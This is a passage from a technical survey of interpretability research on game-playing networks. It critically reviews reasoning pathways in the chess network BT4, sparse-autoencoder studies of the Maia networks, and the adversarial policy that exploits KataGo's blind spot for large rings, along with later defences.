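| Transcoder, layer 13 | a queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |

With a recall of 1.7%, the feature is inactive on about 98 of every 100 squares that fit its description. Lin and colleagues suspect *feature splitting*, in which the dictionary divides a broad concept among several narrow features. If so, "the square that the top move leaves" is too broad a description, and it remains unknown why the feature is active on only some of those squares.

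The rules can also differ from the interpretations they are supposed to test. For the last feature in the table, the interpretation mentions checkmate, but the rule counts any square from which a queen or rook can give check. The feature's precision of 64.5% therefore doesn't measure how well it detects checkmate.

### Building a pathway for one move

Lin and colleagues connect features into what they call a *reasoning pathway* for a chosen move:

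1. Run the network on the position and list the active features on every square.
2. Remove one feature by subtracting its contribution from the network's activations, and let the later layers run as usual.
3. Record how much the probability of the move changes. Repeat this for the other features and keep the most influential ones, 200 in the main case study.
4. Remove each of these features again and measure how much the later ones change. Draw an arrow wherever a later feature changes by more than 10%.
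5. Group features with related meanings and label the groups.

This procedure removes the directions given by the transcoder and Lorsa features from BT4 itself, then uses BT4's original layers to compute the result, so an arrow reflects an effect in the real network. Lin and colleagues mainly study moves with a probability above 25%, of which there can be at most three per position.

### A checkmate that the network ranks second

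In their main example, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The queen comes from h3, and a bishop on d3 protects it on h7. BT4 gives Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8%. It prefers fxg7, in which a pawn takes a knight, with 35.8%, and gives 26.1% to Qxd7. The pathways suggested several interventions:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block information from d3 to h7 in three Lorsa features | 23.4% |
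| Reverse the contributions of those features | 0.7% |
| Copy a rook-protection feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the pawn itself | 91.7% |

The three Lorsa features in the second row pass information about the bishop on d3 to the square h7. Blocking this information lowers the probability of the checkmate by about five points, which supports the interpretation but leaves most of the probability intact. Lin and colleagues attribute the small drop to features with similar functions being spread over several layers.

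The drop to 0.7% doesn't show how much BT4 normally depends on these features. Subtracting a feature's contribution once removes it, but Lin and colleagues subtracted it twice, which leaves an equally large contribution in the opposite direction. Such activations may never occur in BT4's normal play.

The rook-protection feature concerns Black's rook on f7, which protects the knight on g7 but is blocked by that knight from protecting h7. Lin and colleagues conclude from the drop to 9.3% that BT4 takes the rook's defence into account. But their rule for this feature mentions an opposing knight, while their description mentions only the rook. If the feature is specific to protected knights, its absence from the pawn on h7 is not evidence that BT4 recognised the pawn as unprotected.

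The g2 pawn has the largest effect. Removing its feature has almost as large an effect as removing the pawn from the board, which confirms that the feature represents the pawn. This result doesn't explain why a pawn on g2 makes the network miss a checkmate. Perturbation saliency could also have revealed the network's dependence on the pawn.

Lin and colleagues propose that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. They argue that without the pawn protecting the queen on h3, the network treats the queen as unprotected and becomes more likely to move it. To test this, they weakened a feature linked to the queen's protection, again by subtracting its contribution twice. The probability of Qxh7 rose by 3.62%, a small fraction of the 62-point increase from removing the pawn feature. The explanation also implies that Qxd7, another queen move, should become more likely, but removing the pawn feature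 reduced its probability from 26.1% to 0.3%.

Much of the rise in Qxh7's probability comes from changes in the logits of other moves. Removing the pawn feature raises the logit of Qxh7 by 1.5 but lowers the logits of fxg7 and Qxd7 by 3.1 and 4.2. Even if the logit of Qxh7 hadn't changed, its probability would have risen to roughly 70%. A good explanation would therefore have to account for why the two alternatives become so much worse.

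### Do different moves have different pathways?

If each move has its own pathway, an investigator can explain one move without tracing the computation behind all the others, which would be a great advantage in a large action space. Lin and colleagues tested whether moves have separate pathways by comparing the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. They divided the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one.

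| Positions | Overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Top move ahead by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top move ahead by at most 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

They also measured how much removing one feature changes later ones. In positions with a clear favourite, the average change was 67.1% within a pathway and 1.8% between the pathways of the two moves. They conclude that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

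Part of the separation arises because the policy head reads only a move's starting and landing squares. By the last layer, nearly all of the influence comes from these two squares, and two different moves usually share at most one of them.

Measuring influence by probability creates another problem. When two moves share nearly all the probability, raising one move's probability lowers the other's. If influence means support, a feature that favours one move counts as influencing only that move, so the overlap is low by definition. If influence means a change in either direction, the feature counts as influencing both, so the overlap is high by definition. Lin and colleagues' description allows both interpretations. Using logits would avoid the problem.

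The comparison also covers only the top two moves, so it wouldn't detect any shared computation in BT4's early layers that rejects most of the other legal moves.

### What the features leave out

Lin and colleagues report that the sparse modules explain more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they imitate, so nearly 40% could be missing. Whatever the modules miss still influences BT4's moves but can't appear in any pathway. The researchers measured each module's error separately. A stricter test would substitute all the sparse modules into BT4 at once and check whether it still chooses the same moves.

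Interpreting the features takes a lot of human work. Lin and colleagues tried using language models, but these couldn't interpret the features reliably, even with information about where on the board they were active. The researchers used rules to check about twenty of the almost half a million features, and they concede that some of the rest are hard to interpret at all.

They also selected the positions themselves. Besides the missed checkmate, they present four positions in which BT4 chooses well. One is the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues studied. In its pathway, features for a rook attack on h4 influence g6 through a Lorsa feature in the last layer, which fits the earlier evidence of look-ahead. In another, BT4 correctly gives its highest probability, 42.7%, to the sacrifice Ne5. Its pathway includes a later queen move to f7 and a likely reply by Black, but nothing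 about how White's knights work together. These examples show that pathways can be readable, but they don't show how often. The missed checkmate is also unusual, since BT4 solves nearly every mate-in-one puzzle.

### Comparing good and bad lines

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish good plans from bad ones. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, uses pairs of lines from Leela's search, much as Schut and colleagues did for their concept vectors. Each input combines the activations for the starting position with those for a later position in either the preferred line or an inferior one.

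The dictionary has common features $c$, which should be the same for both lines, and differentiating features $d$, which should be active for only one of them. An extra term in the training loss encourages this:

$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1+\lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line, the minus sign marks the inferior one, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. For example, if $d^+=(3,0)$ and $d^-=(0,2)$, every product is zero, so the second part of the loss is zero. If $d^-=(1,2)$ instead, the first feature is active in both lines and this part is 3.

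The features hardly do what the design intends. Poupart trained a probe to tell preferred lines from inferior ones and measured its $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It reached 0.566 with the differentiating features, 0.537 with the common ones and 0.578 with both. If both kinds of line are equally frequent, random guessing gives 0.5. (The text claims that the common features work better than the differentiating ones, but the table shows the opposite.)

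Poupart also describes a feature that seems to represent piece protection and another that seems to represent rook threats. He selected both by hand and did not test them with interventions.

### Networks that learn from human games

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating will make, with 57.1% accuracy. The researchers trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on Maia-3 and found sparse features for forks and pins that activate most strongly on the squares involved.

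Monroe and colleagues annotated the first twenty features from each layer instead of showing only their favourite examples. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this gives a fairer idea of how many are interpretable. They call their results preliminary. Maia-3 learned from human games, so its fork features are not evidence about self-play.

These networks let an investigator change the rating while keeping the position and the weights the same. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used this to study an earlier network, Maia-2. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating, so losing information about these concepts doesn't seem to cause the weaker play.

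Jiao and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and strengthened the features most associated with the relevant concept. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. Lin and colleagues don't report a control like this for their changes in the checkmate position. Retraining only the output layer raised the share to 82.8%. Information that supports the better move was therefore still present at the lowest rating, but the sparse features gave access to only part of it.

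The circuit for a move can also depend on the rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, ablated each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500. He measured the change in the move's logit instead of its probability. He then calculated the average depth of the heads' influence:

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell}m_\ell}$$

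where $m_\ell$ is the total size of the logit changes caused by the heads in layer $\ell$. If layer 2 has a total of 3 and layer 6 has a total of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3.

For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings. For similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. Growing confidence in a move can't fully explain the increase, because the depth also increased for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose.

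One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant influence on forks at every rating. As the rating rose, two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks, and they accounted for 30% of the total influence at the highest rating. A search for the circuit only at a rating of 700 could easily have missed them.

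## A blind spot of Go programs as a test of interpretability

The circuit studies in Go and chess began with behaviours that researchers had picked in advance. Finding a weakness that nobody suspects is harder. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of its time, had such a weakness for years while enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses.

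### A beginner that beats KataGo

They trained this opponent, the *adversary*, much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

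The second adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a large ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes this estimate only one move before the capture. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, even a player with a few months' experience might have found the moves to save the ring.

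The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and its training took about 14% of the computation that KataGo's had.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo with 4,096 simulations is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary is a weak player that lost to a Go novice on the team and ranked as a beginner on a public server after more than 2,300 games.

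More search helps, but slowly. An expert examined ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 simulations per move, had lost to an earlier adversary, and identified the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of these positions. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

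People can also use the adversary's strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot. The expert also beat Leela Zero, and beat the KataGo bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that a beginner should never beat. David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

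### Why self-play left the gap

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't otherwise safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so misjudging them adds almost nothing to the training loss. KataGo also trains against a copy of itself, which has the same blind spot and so has no incentive to set the trap.

Idealised self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of a game with about $10^{172}$ states. The search doesn't easily make up for this because it relies on the same network. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that capture it.

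### Counting around a ring

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer combines a point mainly with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, it may have to pass partial counts from stone to stone. If stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties of its own, the count that it passes to a neighbouring stone $j$ at step $t$ would be roughly

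$$m^{(t)}_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m^{(t-1)}_{k\to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. Each stone adds its own liberties to the counts it receives.

This works for a straight line of 20 stones with a single liberty, because the count travels to both ends and stops, so every stone counts one liberty. If the 20 stones form a ring, again with a single liberty, a stone elsewhere on the ring has received the same liberty from both directions after 20 steps and counts two. After 40 steps the messages have gone around again and it counts four, so the group looks increasingly safe even though it is one move from capture.

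A correct method would have to track which stones it has already counted. That takes more of the network's capacity and would matter in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are common enough for the network to learn them as shapes.

Wu is more than 70% confident that this is roughly what happens, but he described it as a hypothesis without explicit evidence or confirmation. If it is correct, breaking the ring should remove the error even if the tactical situation stays the same, and he reports that this happens in many edited positions. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo misjudge the same kind of position. These observations concern the networks' outputs, but the hypothesis also implies that some internal count keeps growing across layers when the ring is closed and levels off when it is open. Wang and colleagues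 looked at KataGo's activations but did not trace a count, and later studies of defences mainly tested how the programs play.

Wu thinks the same error affects *eyes*, which would be easier to study than liberties. An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes can't be captured. If the network counts one eye twice, it should judge the ring safe whatever surrounds it. Counting too many liberties wouldn't have such a predictable effect, because a group with many liberties but no eyes still dies if all the groups around it are safe.

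Strong players also care less about literal liberties than about how many moves a capture takes. A group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if the opponent has to make a preparatory move first. KataGo receives literal liberty counts in its input, so it has less need to compute them.

### Attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 simulations.

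Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, whose attention can directly link distant parts of the board, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They then trained new adversaries against each program, and the table shows how often these adversaries won by capturing a ring.

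| Defended program | Win rate at 4,096 simulations | Win rate at 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. However, that program became weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo at 4,096 simulations. Another adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stops KataGo from recapturing.

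The new ring attacks vary the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these variations trivial. A network that had learned to avoid double counting should handle them all, but the defended networks seem to have learned to handle only particular kinds of ring.

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the vision transformer's losses that convolution isn't the cause, and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. This counts against the convolution part of Wu's hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out double counting, because a transformer could also learn to pass counts between neighbouring stones. Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better.

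Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two designs in a network with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, and compared it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Starting from 24 positions with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. No adversary was trained against the mixed network, so this result resembles KataGo's early success against the original attack.

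Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the plain network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The plain network was therefore confidently wrong, and the mixed one did about as well as always predicting 0.

Both networks learned from a million human games, not from self-play. The plain network's failure therefore suggests that self-play isn't necessary for the blind spot, and the vision transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't either. The training sets probably share a lack of large rings. According to Wu, a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. So the rarity of such positions is the better-supported half of his explanation.

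### What explanations could have revealed

Wang and colleagues ran one experiment on KataGo's internal computation, in which they compared activations. How well saliency maps, game summaries, probes and circuit studies would have done has to be inferred from how these methods work.

A *saliency map* explains one position, so someone would first have had to pick a position with a large ring. The map might then have highlighted the ring, since removing a stone opens it and could lower the network's confidence. But that would have looked reasonable, because a group that size ought to matter. A map for KataGo's chosen move would have been even less useful if that move was elsewhere on the board, because the mistake is a failure to defend the ring.

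Now that the weakness is known, researchers can test for it directly by perturbing positions. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring. The change altered the true score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This test has a known right answer, which a saliency map rarely has.

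A summary of ordinary games would almost certainly have missed the problem. If at most one game in a thousand contains such a ring, 50 recorded games have less than a 5% chance of including one. Even if one had appeared, HIGHLIGHTS would probably have skipped it, because a network that rates every move as winning gives them all similar Q-values. Summaries of games against the adversary would reveal the pattern quickly, as they did for the expert who learned the attack from them.

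A *probe* for liberties could have been misleading. If 0.1% of the test positions contain a large ring, a probe could be wrong about every ring and still be 99.9% accurate. In KataGo, it might also succeed just by reading the liberty counts from the input. A better experiment today would train a probe for eyes on ordinary positions, then apply it to pairs of positions that differ only in whether the ring is closed. If the network double counts, the probe's estimate should jump when the ring closes. But the probe might also fail on rings because it was never trained on them.

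A *circuit study* might have predicted the failure from ordinary positions alone. If researchers had worked out how a network counts eyes and found no mechanism for tracking which stones it had already counted, they could have inferred that rings would cause errors. This would have required a far more complete account than the ladder study achieved. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, wrote in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that a group working on a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far".

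Such a study could start from the comparison of activations. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo on three pairs of positions with closed or broken rings. Two of the 256 channels in layer 26 stood out because they differed across the whole board. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe whether closed or broken, and it disappeared in a control pair where the ring was broken in both positions. The same channels also differed between the original network and one trained on ring positions.

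These channels may only reflect the network's estimate of who is winning. That would explain why they change across the whole board, why they change less when the ring is safe, and why training on rings affects them. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause of the problem.

An experimenter could use activation patching to test whether the channels matter, by copying their activations from the position with the broken ring into the one with the closed ring and checking whether KataGo's confidence falls. Testing Wu's hypothesis would require intervening in earlier layers, for example by blocking the information that passes through one stone of the ring while leaving the board unchanged. If double counting causes the error, cutting the loop inside the network should correct KataGo's judgement, just as breaking the ring on the board does.
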